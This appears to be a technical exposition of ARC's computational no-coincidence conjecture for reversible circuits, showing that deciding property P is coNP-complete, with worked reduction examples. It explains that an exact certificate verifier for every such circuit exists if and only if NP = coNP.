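# Why short certificates for every circuit would make NP equal coNP, and whether random circuits avoid it

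## Certificates, NP and coNP, and the conjecture about reversible circuits

The computational no-coincidence conjecture is an open problem in complexity theory, the part of computer science that sorts questions by how much computation it takes to answer them. It concerns reversible circuits, which are logic circuits whose output always determines their input. According to the conjecture, whenever such a circuit has a certain property that almost no random circuit has, there is a short string that lets a fast algorithm identify the circuit as having it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI alignment, formulated the conjecture in 2023 and published it in February 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The conjecture is close to the claim that NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe to be false. It differs only in allowing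 the algorithm to wrongly identify up to 1% of random circuits as having the property.

### From an informal principle to a formal one

The idea comes from pure mathematics. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Timothy Gowers (2023) tries to explain why his colleagues feel sure of things that nobody has proved. Most of them believe, for instance, that π is a normal number, meaning that in its decimal expansion every digit turns up a tenth of the time, every pair of digits a hundredth of the time, and so on. Nobody is close to a proof, or has even ruled out that all the digits are 0 or 1 from some point onwards. Gowers argues that if π were not normal, there would have to be a reason for the bias, and that almost any reason he can imagine would make the bias visible within the first million digits. Computers had produced 62.8 trillion digits when he wrote,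 and no bias had shown up. His claim that a bias would need a reason rests on what he calls the no-coincidence principle, that anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence has a reason behind it.

One of his examples is an apparent coincidence that has a reason. The number $e^{\pi\sqrt{163}}$ equals 262537412640768743.99999999999925…, which is within $10^{-12}$ of a whole number. This happens because the number has a series expansion that begins with $640320^3 + 744$, and all the later terms are tiny.

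A reason in this sense need not be a proof. ARC's example is Chebyshev's bias: primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 tend to be more common than those that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians understand heuristically why this happens, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

All this is informal, since "outrageous" and "reason" have no definitions. ARC chose circuits as a setting in which both words could be defined. Gowers states a similar principle, about miracles instead of coincidences, but limits it to sufficiently natural statements. ARC's version covers every circuit with the property, including circuits that no mathematician would have a reason to write down.

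ARC is interested in the conjecture because it hopes to use the structure inside trained neural networks to explain why they make far smaller errors on their training data than random networks do. It believes such explanations exist because it holds the general view that surprising mathematical structure has a reason. ARC writes that a refutation of the conjecture might lead it to change its research direction.

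### Reversible circuits and property P

An AND gate loses information. It returns 0 on the inputs 00, 01 and 10, so an output of 0 doesn't determine the input. A gate is reversible if it has as many output bits as input bits and different inputs always give different outputs, which makes it a bijection. The Toffoli gate, on three bits, flips the last bit when the first two are both 1 and otherwise changes nothing. Jordan (2013), in *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete*, names it as one of the two most standard reversible gates, along with the Fredkin gate, which swaps the last two bits when the first is 1.

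A reversible circuit is a circuit whose gates are all bijections. A chain of bijections is a bijection, so the whole circuit permutes its input strings, and running the gates backwards undoes the permutation. A reversible circuit can still simulate any ordinary circuit with *s* gates, using some spare wires and a number of gates proportional to *s*, by a basic result in *Limitations of Noisy Reversible Computation*.

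ARC's circuits have 3*n* wires, where *n* can be any whole number. Such a circuit has **property P** if no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros. The first 2*n* bits of such an input are free, so the condition must hold for all $2^{2n}$ of these inputs.

ARC's example is the circuit that negates every bit with 3*n* NOT gates, one on each wire. It has property P because an input ending in *n* zeros comes out ending in *n* ones. A circuit with just a NOT gate on the last wire also has the property. The circuit that leaves every bit unchanged lacks it. So does any circuit that contains only Toffoli and Fredkin gates, because both gates send 000 to 000 and the all-zeros input therefore comes out as all zeros.

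For *n* = 1, there are 8! = 40,320 bijections on three bits. Property P holds for the 4! × 4! = 576 that send the four strings ending in 0 to the four strings ending in 1, or one in 70. The share of permutations with property P falls extremely fast as *n* grows, which is why ARC regards the property as an outrageous coincidence.

Two drafts that ARC discarded help explain the definition, which looks arbitrary on its own. The first used ordinary circuits with *n* input bits and one output bit, and the property of always returning 1. But under some natural ways of drawing a random circuit, most circuits compute a constant function, so always returning 1 is unsurprising. An algorithm could also run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if every output was 1, without a string to help it. The second draft used circuits with 2*n* input bits and *n* output bits, and the property of never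 returning the all-zeros string. Sampling doesn't work for this property, because the inputs that give all zeros may be too rare to find, but the problem of random circuits being constant remained. ARC then switched to reversible circuits, which cannot compute a constant function. To ARC's knowledge, this removed the remaining problem.

### Verifiers and certificates

Checking property P by trying all the inputs is feasible only when *n* is very small. With *n* = 100, the circuit has 300 wires, and $2^{200}$ inputs (about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰) end in a hundred zeros. For the circuit that negates every bit, it is enough to see that the last wire passes through one NOT gate and nothing else. A short note saying so, which anyone can check against the circuit diagram, settles the question for all $2^{200}$ inputs.

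A *verifier* is a polynomial-time algorithm V that reads a circuit C and a string π, then accepts or rejects. "Polynomial-time" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the length of V's input, so a running time of $n^5$ qualifies but $2^n$ does not. The string π is the *certificate*, which ARC calls an advice string, and its length must also be polynomial in the size of C.

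V *accepts a circuit* if at least one of the exponentially many possible certificates makes it accept. It rejects the circuit only if all of them fail. A certificate counts no matter how long it would take to find.

### NP, coNP and satisfiability

Complexity theorists had studied certificates of this kind long before ARC, and their standard example is satisfiability. Take the formula

(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z).

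The question is whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes the whole formula true. Setting x to true, y to false and z to true does, as anyone can check by substituting the values. This satisfying assignment is a certificate for the answer "yes", and such a certificate is quick to check even when the formula has thousands of variables.

NP is the class of yes/no questions whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. Satisfiability is in NP. coNP is the class of yes/no questions whose "no" answers have such certificates. "Is this formula *un*satisfiable?" is in coNP, because a satisfying assignment proves that the answer is "no".

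It is much less clear what could certify that a formula is unsatisfiable. Consider

(x or y) and (x or not y) and (not x or y) and (not x or not y).

Each of the four possible assignments violates one of the four brackets, so a list of the four violations is a certificate. With *m* variables, the list has $2^m$ lines. Some large formulas still have a short refutation. For example, if a formula requires both "x" and "not x", pointing to those two requirements is enough. But nobody has found a scheme that provides a short certificate for every unsatisfiable formula.

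Property P has the same asymmetry. To show that a circuit lacks it, one can give a single input ending in *n* zeros and run the circuit to check that the output also ends in *n* zeros. So the question "does C have property P?" lies in coNP. We lack a comparable general way to show that a circuit has the property.

A *reduction* is a polynomial-time translation that turns each instance of one question into an instance of another with the same answer. If question A reduces to question B, and "yes" answers to B have short certificates, then "yes" answers to A do too, because one can translate an instance of A and check the certificate for the translation. A question is *coNP-complete* if it lies in coNP and every coNP question reduces to it. Unsatisfiability is coNP-complete, as Jordan derives from a theorem that Stephen Cook proved in 1971. Property P is also coNP-complete. Short certificates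 for either one would therefore give short certificates for everything in coNP.

### What NP = coNP would mean

If NP and coNP were equal, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short certificate of its unsatisfiability. Equivalently, every tautology (a formula that is true under every assignment) would have a short proof, because a formula is unsatisfiable exactly when its negation is a tautology.

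Cook and Reckhow (1979) proved in *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems* that NP = coNP if and only if some propositional proof system is *polynomially bounded*. They define a proof system as any polynomial-time function *f* whose outputs are exactly the tautologies, and a string *x* counts as a proof of the formula *f*(*x*). For a textbook calculus, *f* checks *x* line by line. It returns the last line if each line follows from earlier ones by the rules, and a fixed tautology otherwise. A proof system is polynomially bounded if, for some polynomial *p*, every tautology of length *m* has a proof of length at most *p*(*m*).

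If such a system exists, a proof in it serves as a certificate that a formula is a tautology, so the question "is this formula a tautology?" is in NP. By Cook's theorem, every NP question reduces to "is this formula *not* a tautology?" The opposite of every NP question therefore reduces to "is this formula a tautology?" and is also in NP, so NP = coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, some verifier accepts exactly the tautologies, and a record of one of its accepting runs can serve as the proof.

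Cook and Reckhow conjectured that no conventional proof system is polynomially bounded. Their definition also allows very unconventional systems, so proving the conjecture would not quite settle whether NP equals coNP. In the systems for which lower bounds exist, some simple truths require long proofs. Krajíček, in *The Cook-Reckhow definition*, calls the formulas that express the pigeonhole principle (*n* + 1 pigeons do not fit into *n* holes without sharing) the prime example of tautologies that are hard to prove in the weaker systems.

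Another reason to doubt that NP = coNP is that it would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes above NP and coNP whose questions alternate "there is" with "for all". An example is whether there is an *x* such that for every *y* there is a *z* with some easily checked relation between the three. Most theorists expect each additional alternation to allow new questions. If NP = coNP, one could rewrite the innermost "there is" as a "for all", or the other way round, and merge it with the quantifier in front of it. Repeating this step would remove one alternation at a time until the whole hierarchy collapsed to NP.

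NP = coNP is a weaker claim than P = NP. Here P is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time without a certificate, and it is unrelated to property P. An algorithm that answers a question also answers its opposite if we swap "yes" and "no", so P = NP would imply NP = coNP. The converse is unknown, because every unsatisfiable formula might have a short certificate that no fast algorithm could find.

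This matters for reading the opinion polls, which are mostly cited on P versus NP. William Gasarch, in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, found that 61% of respondents believed P ≠ NP in 2002, 83% in 2012 and 88% (of 124 people) in 2019. *Guess Which Way?* (2024) gives 99% for the experts among the 2019 respondents. The rise came largely from the disappearance of "don't know", which 22% had answered in 2002. Among those who took a side, the share was 87% in 2002 and 88% in 2019. Someone who believes P ≠ NP can consistently believe that NP = coNP, so these numbers are at best an upper bound on how many reject NP = coNP. The way researchers write is better evidence of the field's opinion. Jordan, for example, calls coNP ≠ NP the standard assumption and derives consequences from it in passing.

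Gowers' argument against P = NP also gives a reason to doubt that NP = coNP. If P = NP, the fact that people can multiply quickly would by itself guarantee that they can factorise quickly, which Gowers sees as a miracle that nobody can imagine an explanation for. One can make a similar argument about NP = coNP, because it would mean that if solutions to a problem are easy to check, there must be a short proof whenever no solution exists.

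### The two conjectures side by side

With these definitions, the conjecture that ARC published and its stricter relative take three lines each.

| | Worst-case conjecture | Averaged conjecture (ARC's) |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier | There is one polynomial-time verifier V for all reversible circuits | The same |
| Circuits with property P | V accepts every one of them, on a certificate of polynomial length | The same |
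| The limit on acceptance | **V accepts no circuit without property P** | **V accepts at most 1% of random reversible circuits** |

The two conjectures differ only in the last row. Without that row, both would be trivial, because a verifier that accepts everything meets the other requirements. A verifier that rejects everything meets the last requirement in either column but fails the one above it.

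ARC defines a random circuit as one with *n*² layers, each containing *n* three-wire gates, with each of the 3*n* wires entering exactly one gate per layer. The assignment of wires to gates is random, and each gate is chosen uniformly from the 40,320 bijections on three bits. For *n* = 100, the circuit has a million gates. ARC says the details of this definition probably matter little as long as the circuits are deep enough to mix their inputs well.

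ARC's last clause is that no accepting certificate exists for 99% of random reversible circuits, and ARC remarks that changing 99% to 100% would make the statement equivalent to NP = coNP. Taken literally, the 100% version would contradict itself, because the circuit that negates every bit can be drawn at random (one layer of gates that each negate three bits, then layers of gates that do nothing), and V has to accept it. ARC must mean a version that applies the clause only to circuits without property P, as the worst-case conjecture does in the table. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* adds the same restriction to the 99% clause. This makes the averaged conjecture slightly weaker, but the difference is negligible if almost no random circuit has property P.

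A *false acceptance* is a circuit that lacks property P but that V accepts on some certificate. The worst-case conjecture allows no false acceptances. The averaged conjecture allows them up to an exception rate ε (1% in ARC's statement), without restricting which circuits they are.

Neither version requires the certificate to be an explanation in the ordinary sense. ARC concedes in a footnote that a verifier might satisfy its conjecture with strings that have no natural reading as descriptions of a circuit's structure, though ARC hopes to find a verifier that judges structure. ARC also suspects that certificates barely longer than the circuit's description would be enough, which is a stronger claim than the conjecture states.

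## Why deciding property P is coNP-complete

Deciding whether a circuit has property P is in coNP because a single input that violates the property shows that the circuit lacks it, as *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* explains. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) claims only that the problem is *coNP-hard*, meaning that every coNP problem reduces to it. Proving this requires a construction that turns any logical formula into a reversible circuit that has property P exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. ARC sketches one in a footnote. The idea is sound, but ARC states the result backwards and doesn't say where the circuit stores its intermediate results.

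### ARC's reduction, with its last line corrected

Unsatisfiability is coNP-complete, so it is enough to reduce unsatisfiability to property P. Let D be an ordinary circuit with one output bit. A formula is a special case, with a gate for each "and", "or" and "not". D is unsatisfiable if it never outputs 1. We want to turn D into a reversible circuit that has property P exactly when D is unsatisfiable.

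ARC takes a D with *n* input bits and divides the 3*n* wires into three blocks *x*, *y* and *z* of *n* bits each. It then defines

$$C'(x,y,z) = \begin{cases} (x,y,z) & \text{if } D(x)=1,\\ (x,y,\overline{z}) & \text{if } D(x)=0,\end{cases}$$

where $\overline{z}$ is *z* with every bit flipped. The block *y* does nothing except bring the number of wires up to 3*n*. C′ is a bijection because *x* comes out unchanged. Anyone who has the output can compute D(*x*), work out whether C′ flipped *z*, and flip it back if so.

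Property P concerns only inputs where *z* is all zeros. If D(*x*) = 1 for some *x*, then *z* stays all zeros for that *x* and C′ lacks property P. If D(*x*) = 0, the output ends in *n* ones. So C′ has property P if and only if D(*x*) = 0 for every *x*, meaning D is unsatisfiable.

ARC's footnote ends with "satisfiable" instead, as does the copy on ARC's Alignment Forum page. Two trivial cases show that this is a mistake. If D always outputs 0, it is unsatisfiable, and C′ flips *z* on every input, so it has property P. If D always outputs 1, it is satisfiable, and C′ changes nothing, so it lacks the property.

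The one-word difference matters because the printed version would settle a famous open problem. Suppose that C′ had property P exactly when D was satisfiable. Then for every unsatisfiable D, C′ would lack the property, so some input ending in *n* zeros would give an output ending in *n* zeros. That input would be a short certificate that D is unsatisfiable, since anyone could build C′ from D and run it on that input. Since unsatisfiability is coNP-complete, NP would then equal coNP, without any conjecture about random circuits.

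For the same reason, no other choice of C′ can make the printed line true unless NP = coNP. Swapping the two cases in the definition doesn't fix the line either. C′ would then have property P exactly when D outputs 1 on every input, and deciding whether a circuit is such a tautology is also coNP-complete. ARC's claim of coNP-hardness still holds, because the corrected line provides the reduction from unsatisfiability that the claim requires.

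### Where the circuit does its intermediate work

The reduction is still incomplete because ARC defines C′ as a function, whereas a reduction has to produce a circuit, that is, a list of small gates. Each gate acts on only three wires, so the circuit must compute D(*x*) in steps and store the intermediate values somewhere. An ordinary circuit can use a new wire for each intermediate value, but a reversible circuit has the same 3*n* wires throughout and cannot erase one to make room.

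The circuit can use the *n* wires in *z* as scratch space (such wires are known as *ancillas*), because they are all zero on every input relevant to property P. The wires in *y* aren't guaranteed to be zero, since property P ranges over every possible setting of *y*. The only requirement is that *z* has enough wires, and we can choose *n* to be as large as we need.

Let D have *m* inputs and *s* gates, where each gate reads at most two wires and outputs one bit. Choose *n* so that *n* ≥ *s* + 1 and 2*n* ≥ *m*. The inputs of D go on the first *m* wires, and any other wires among the first 2*n* stay idle. The last *n* wires include *s* work wires $w_1, \dots, w_s$, one for each gate of D, and a flag wire *f*.

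Each gate of D then needs a reversible replacement. If a gate *g* reads the wires *u* and *v* and has the work wire *w*, the replacement is

$$(u,v,w) \mapsto (u,v,\,w \oplus g(u,v)),$$

which flips *w* if *g*(*u*, *v*) = 1 and otherwise does nothing. Kuperberg and Samperton (2017), in *Computational complexity and 3-manifolds and zombies*, call this the *reversible dilation* of *g*. If *w* starts at 0, it ends up holding *g*(*u*, *v*). A second application flips *w* back, so the dilation is its own inverse. The Toffoli gate, for example, is the dilation of AND. ARC allows all 40,320 bijections on three bits as gates, so each dilation counts as a single gate. And because *u* and *v* come through unchanged, later gates can read them again without the circuit having to make copies.

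The whole circuit has three stages:

1. Apply the dilations of D's gates in order. This takes *s* gates, and afterwards $w_s$ holds D(*x*).
2. Flip *f* if $w_s$ = 0. This takes one gate.
3. Apply the dilations again in reverse order. This takes another *s* gates.

That makes 2*s* + 1 gates. The third stage, called *uncomputation*, returns the work wires to zero. The second stage changes only *f*, which none of the dilations reads, so the last *s* gates undo the first *s*.

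When the circuit's input ends in *n* zeros, the last *n* wires all return to 0 except possibly *f*, which ends as 1 if D(*x*) = 0 and 0 if D(*x*) = 1. So the output ends in *n* zeros exactly when D(*x*) = 1, and the circuit has property P exactly when D is unsatisfiable. ARC's function flips all *n* bits of *z* when D(*x*) = 0, but flipping one is enough.

On inputs that don't end in *n* zeros, this circuit may differ from ARC's C′. If some work wires start at 1, the first stage's result is unreliable, so the flag may flip when it shouldn't. The circuit is still a bijection because all its gates are, and property P places no condition on such inputs.

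### Two worked examples

Let D be the formula "*a* and *b*", which is satisfiable. It has one gate, so *s* = 1, and *n* = 2 is large enough. The reversible circuit has six wires: *a*, *b*, two idle wires, *w* and *f*. Its three gates are, in order, a Toffoli gate that flips *w* if *a* and *b* are both 1, a gate that flips *f* if *w* = 0, and the same Toffoli gate again. On inputs that end in two zeros, the circuit does the following.

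| *a*, *b* | *w* after gate 1 | *f* after gate 2 | *w*, *f* after gate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | **0, 0** |

Property P fails when *a* = *b* = 1. For instance, the circuit maps the input 110000 to itself. The two idle wires can take any values, so four of the sixteen inputs ending in two zeros violate the property.

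The example also shows why the circuit needs the third gate. Without it, *w* would still be 1 at the end when *a* = *b* = 1, and the output would end in 10. The other three rows would end in 01 as before. No output would end in 00, so the shortened circuit would have property P even though the formula is satisfiable.

If the workspace isn't clean, the flag can go up even when *a* and *b* are both 1. On the input 110010, *w* starts at 1. The first gate turns it to 0, the second flips *f*, and the third turns *w* back to 1, which gives 110011. This doesn't affect property P because the input doesn't end in two zeros.

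For an unsatisfiable example, take the earlier formula with four brackets, writing *a* and *b* for its variables:

(*a* or *b*) and (*a* or not *b*) and (not *a* or *b*) and (not *a* or not *b*).

If a gate can negate its inputs, each bracket needs only one gate. Joining the four brackets takes three AND gates, so *s* = 7. We can take *n* = 8, which gives 24 wires and 15 gates. In the table, $w_1$ to $w_4$ hold the values of the four brackets, $w_5$ is the AND of the first two, $w_6$ is the AND of the last two, and $w_7$ is the value of the formula.

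| *a*, *b* | $w_1\,w_2\,w_3\,w_4$ | $w_5\,w_6$ | $w_7$ | *f* after stage 2 | last eight wires at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 1 1 1 | 0 1 | 0 | 1 | 00000001 |
| 0, 1 | 1 0 1 1 | 0 1 | 0 | 1 | 00000001 |
| 1, 0 | 1 1 0 1 | 1 0 | 0 | 1 | 00000001 |
| 1, 1 | 1 1 1 0 | 1 0 | 0 | 1 | 00000001 |

The fourteen idle wires have no effect, so all $2^{16}$ = 65,536 inputs that end in eight zeros give outputs that end in 00000001. The circuit therefore has property P.

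Here the reason the circuit has property P fits into four rows. For other formulas, the reason is less obvious. If D encodes the claim that *k* + 1 pigeons fit into *k* holes without sharing, the reversible circuit has property P because the pigeons don't fit. In general, whatever makes a formula unsatisfiable is also why the corresponding circuit has property P, so a certificate scheme for P would have to cover all of these reasons.

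### Making the output one of ARC's circuits

The circuits above have only 2*s* + 1 gates, but we can pad them to the *n*² layers of *n* gates that ARC's random circuits have. Put one useful gate in each layer, and group the remaining 3*n* − 3 wires into threes, each with a gate that changes nothing. (The identity is one of the 40,320 bijections.) A useful gate that needs fewer than three wires takes an extra one and leaves it alone. There are always enough layers, because *n* ≥ *s* + 1 gives

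$$n^2 \ge (s+1)^2 = s^2 + 2s + 1 \ge 2s+1,$$

and identity gates fill the layers left over. In the "*a* and *b*" example, the three useful gates take three of the four layers. In the second example, they take 15 of the 64.

So deciding property P remains coNP-complete even if we consider only circuits that ARC's random process can produce. The padding makes the circuits much larger, but their size stays polynomial. For example, a formula with 1,000 gates needs *n* = 1,001, and the resulting circuit has about a billion gates, of which only 2,001 are useful.

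A random draw can produce these circuits, but the chance is negligible. The second example has 512 gates after padding, and 497 of them do nothing. The chance that a random draw makes those 497 gates all the identity is $40320^{-497}$, or about $10^{-2289}$. Hardness here concerns the worst circuits, so we can't infer from it how hard a typical random circuit is.

### Other hard questions about reversible circuits

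The method is much older than ARC's conjecture. Kuperberg and Samperton used it in topology to show that it is hard to count certain maps from the fundamental group of a three-dimensional space to a fixed finite group. As a step in their proof, they show that it is NP-hard to decide whether a reversible circuit with an even number of wires has an input with zeros on a prescribed half of its bits that gives an output with zeros on a prescribed half. Apart from the proportion of zeros, this is the same as deciding whether property P *fails*. They regard such results as standard but wrote out a proof because they couldn't find one.

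Their circuit also computes the answer, records its negation on an extra wire, and runs the computation backwards. They also want to keep the *number* of solutions the same, which takes more care. If their circuit has surplus input wires, they end by copying these onto wires that must output zero, so an input with a 1 on any surplus wire isn't a solution. Property P depends only on whether a bad input exists, so it doesn't matter that the two idle wires in the "*a* and *b*" example turned one bad assignment into four bad inputs.

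The question is hard only because it restricts both the circuit's input and its output. If it restricted only the output, requiring it to end in *n* zeros, the answer would always be yes, and we could find a suitable input by running the circuit backwards from any such output.

Jordan studied two versions of the problem of deciding whether two reversible circuits are equivalent. Two circuits are *weakly equivalent* if they compute the same function when the ancillas start at zero and we ignore the surplus outputs. They are *strongly equivalent* if they agree on every input and on every output wire. Weak equivalence is easy to prove coNP-complete. Strong equivalence is harder to analyse, because a construction must work even when its ancillas start with arbitrary values.

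Property P is between the two. Like weak equivalence, it lets us assume a clean workspace at the start. But the workspace is part of the output that has to end in zeros, so we cannot leave it dirty, as we can in weak equivalence, and the reduction therefore needs its third stage.

To handle strong equivalence, Jordan uses Barrington's theorem, which replaces a formula with a sequence of instructions for permuting five objects. Each instruction reads one input bit and applies one permutation if the bit is 0 and another if it is 1. Together, the instructions shift the five objects round a cycle if the formula is true and leave them where they were if it is false. A formula of depth *d* (the largest number of gates on any path through it) needs at most $4^d$ instructions. Polynomial-size formulas that are an AND of ORs have logarithmic depth, so for them $4^d$ is polynomial.

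In Jordan's circuit, the five objects are the bits on five extra wires, and a sixth wire, which is meant to hold a 1, helps the gates carry out the instructions. The circuit has four steps: swap two of the five wires if the sixth holds a 1, run the instructions, swap the same two wires again under the same condition, and undo the instructions. If the sixth wire holds a 0, neither swap happens and the instructions cancel, whatever they did. If it holds a 1 and the formula is false, the two swaps cancel. The circuit can change the bits only if the sixth wire holds a 1 and the formula is true. So the circuit is strongly equivalent to one that does nothing exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

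Jordan's result holds even for circuits made only of Toffoli gates or only of Fredkin gates. But circuits made only of Toffoli and Fredkin gates never have property P, so deciding it for them is trivial. Deciding it becomes hard once the circuits also include gates that can turn zeros into ones, like the one that sets the flag in the second stage of the reduction.

In *Quantum Uncomputation of Clean and Dirty Ancilla Qubits*, Liu, Zhou and Meng (2026) adapt Jordan's construction to a problem from quantum programming, which is to decide whether a circuit's ancillas can be restored without disturbing its result. For reversible circuits on ordinary bits, this means deciding whether the circuit still computes a bijection when some inputs are fixed at 0 and the outputs on the same wires are ignored. They prove that this problem is coNP-complete. Membership in coNP again follows from a short refutation,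 which here is a pair of inputs with the same output.

To prove hardness, they allow NOT gates, so they can drop Jordan's sixth wire. Their circuit needs five extra wires however long the formula is. It sends the bits (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*) on those wires to (*b*, *c*, *d*, *e*, *a*) if the formula is true and leaves them alone if it is false. We fix the first bit at 0 and ignore that wire's output. If the formula is true, (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) give the same remaining output, because the shift moves the only 1 onto the ignored wire. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the circuit never changes anything, and the remaining function is a bijection.

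The same five wires give a reduction to property P that uses fewer wires. They are placed among the last *n* wires, which start at zero. The new circuit applies a NOT gate to the first of the five, runs the circuit of Liu and colleagues, and then applies a NOT gate to the fifth. If the formula is true, the shift carries the 1 from the first wire to the fifth, where the last gate turns it back to 0, and the output ends in *n* zeros. If the formula is false, the first and fifth wires both end at 1. The new circuit therefore has property P exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. *n* now only needs to be at least 5 and at least half the number of variables, so the four-bracket formula fits on 15 wires instead of 24.

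This method needs more gates. That formula has depth 3, so Barrington's theorem allows up to 64 instructions. They all act on the same five wires and so need separate layers, but ARC's circuits with *n* = 5 have only 25 layers. In general, a formula with *k* brackets has depth *d* of at least $\log_2 k$, so the bound 4^*d* is at least *k*², and *n*² layers can hold that many steps only if *n* is at least *k*. With this bound, *n* must still grow with the length of the formula for circuits of ARC's shape, much as it does when every gate has its own work wire.

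## From a certificate for every circuit to NP = coNP

The reduction turns unsatisfiable formulas into circuits with property P and satisfiable formulas into circuits without it. A verifier is *exact* if it satisfies the worst-case conjecture, which means it accepts all circuits with property P and no others. An exact verifier could therefore be used to certify unsatisfiability, and with it everything else in coNP. Such a verifier exists if and only if NP = coNP.

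### From an exact verifier to NP = coNP

Suppose V is exact. Let |C| be the length of C's description, and let *p* be a polynomial such that every circuit C with property P has a certificate of length at most *p*(|C|) that V accepts.

1. The question "does C have property P?" is in NP, because V checks short certificates for its "yes" answers and is never fooled when the answer is "no".
2. Take an unsatisfiable formula F of length *m*. The reduction builds a circuit $C_F$ from F in at most *q*(*m*) steps, for some polynomial *q*, so the description of $C_F$ has at most *q*(*m*) symbols. Because F is unsatisfiable, $C_F$ has property P. V therefore accepts $C_F$ on a certificate of length at most *p*(*q*(*m*)), which is still polynomial in *m*.
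3. Let W be the algorithm that reads a formula F and a string π, builds $C_F$, and runs V on $C_F$ and π. If F is unsatisfiable, W accepts the certificate from step 2. If F is satisfiable, $C_F$ lacks property P, and V rejects it whatever π is. So unsatisfiability is in NP.
4. Every coNP question reduces to unsatisfiability. A verifier for such a question can translate the instance into a formula and then run W. So every coNP question is in NP.
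5. Let A be any question in NP. The opposite question, with "yes" and "no" exchanged, is in coNP, and by step 4 it is also in NP. The "no" answers to A therefore have short certificates, which puts A in coNP. Each class contains the other, so NP = coNP.

The last two steps follow the proof that Cook and Reckhow gave for tautologies.

Step 4 would give short certificates for a problem Krajíček mentions, that of showing that two networks are not isomorphic. Two networks are *isomorphic* if relabelling the points of one gives the other. Such a relabelling certifies that they are isomorphic, but nobody knows a general short certificate that no such relabelling exists. With an exact verifier V, we could get one by writing a formula whose satisfying assignments are the successful relabellings, turning it into a reversible circuit, and using V's certificate for that circuit.

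The certificates would be long, but far shorter than a truth table. A formula with 500 variables and 1,000 gates becomes a circuit with 2,001 gates (V handles circuits of every shape, so we can skip the padding). If V needed certificates as long as the square of the number of gates, about four million symbols would establish that the formula is unsatisfiable. Its truth table has $2^{500}$ rows, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰.

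### From NP = coNP to an exact verifier

The converse has a shorter proof. Deciding property P is in coNP, so if NP = coNP, it is also in NP. This means some polynomial-time verifier accepts a polynomial-length certificate for every circuit with property P and for no other circuit. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* gives this argument in a footnote.

Given a circuit C with *s* gates, such a verifier would write a formula with one variable for each of the 3*n* input bits and three new variables for the outputs of each gate. Each gate sends each of the eight possible three-bit inputs to a fixed output, which takes 24 brackets to express, one for each combination of a three-bit input and an output bit. Another 2*n* brackets set the last *n* input bits and the last *n* output bits to 0. An assignment that satisfies the formula is a complete record of a run that violates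 property P, so the formula is unsatisfiable exactly when C has the property. With *n* = 100 and 1,000 gates, the formula has 3,300 variables and 24,200 brackets. If NP = coNP, every unsatisfiable formula of this kind has a short certificate, which the verifier checks.

A mathematician might learn nothing about the circuit from such a certificate. It is a proof in whichever proof system turns out to be polynomially bounded, and Cook and Reckhow doubt that every system fitting their definition is natural.

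An exact verifier has no false acceptances, so it also meets the averaged conjecture's limit on them. NP = coNP therefore implies the averaged conjecture. Refuting the averaged conjecture would therefore prove NP ≠ coNP, and hence P ≠ NP. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* gives this as a reason to expect that a refutation will be hard to find, although its author leans towards thinking the conjecture false.

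### What "100%" has to mean

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) equates NP = coNP with the 100% version of its conjecture. That version contradicts itself if read literally. When *n* = 1, a random circuit is a single gate, so V would have to reject all 40,320 gates and also accept the 576 of them that have property P.

Glauber De Bona, the computer scientist who wrote *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, noticed the problem and asked whether "random reversible circuits" should mean random circuits *for which property P is false*. In the exchange, collected in *All of glauberdebona's Comments + Replies*, Jacob Hilton of ARC replied that the two versions are equivalent if the share of random circuits with property P tends to zero, which ARC thinks very likely. If it did not tend to zero, Hilton said, P would no longer be an outrageous coincidence and ARC would probably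 have to abandon the conjecture. He was happy with either version but found De Bona's a bit more natural.

Hilton's answer resolves the question for 99% and large *n*. At *n* = 1, even the 99% clause fails as printed, because the 576 gates that V must accept are 1.4% of the total. This failure arises only because *n* is so small, and De Bona's wording removes it. At 100%, the restriction is necessary for every *n*, because a single circuit with property P produces a contradiction.

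With the restriction in place, "100% of random circuits without property P" means every such circuit that ARC's process can produce, because for each *n* the process has only finitely many outcomes, all with positive probability. With infinitely many outcomes, probability 1 can allow exceptions. For example, a point chosen at random on a line segment is irrational with probability 1, although the segment contains infinitely many rational points. For *n* = 2, ARC's process produces circuits with four layers. In each layer, the six wires split between two gates in one of 20 ways, and each gate is one of 40,320 possible gates, so any particular outcome has a probability of about $10^{-42}$. If V falsely accepted one of these circuits, its exception rate would be tiny but not zero.

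ARC's process produces only circuits with *n*² layers of *n* gates, and an exact verifier has to handle all reversible circuits, but we can enlarge any reversible circuit to fit ARC's shape. Given a circuit on 3*n* wires with *s* gates, we choose *N* so that *N* ≥ *n* and *N*² ≥ *s*. We add 2(*N* − *n*) idle wires to the first block and *N* − *n* to the last, then pad the circuit with identity gates as before. When the input ends in *N* zeros, the idle wires in the last block start and finish at zero, so the larger circuit has property P exactly when the original does. A verifier that makes no mistakes on circuits of ARC's shape can therefore serve as an exact verifier for every reversible circuit.

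### Weakening the conditions

The proof requires that V's certificates are short, that V accepts only circuits with property P, and that V accepts every such circuit. If we drop any one of these conditions, a verifier meeting the other two exists whether or not NP = coNP.

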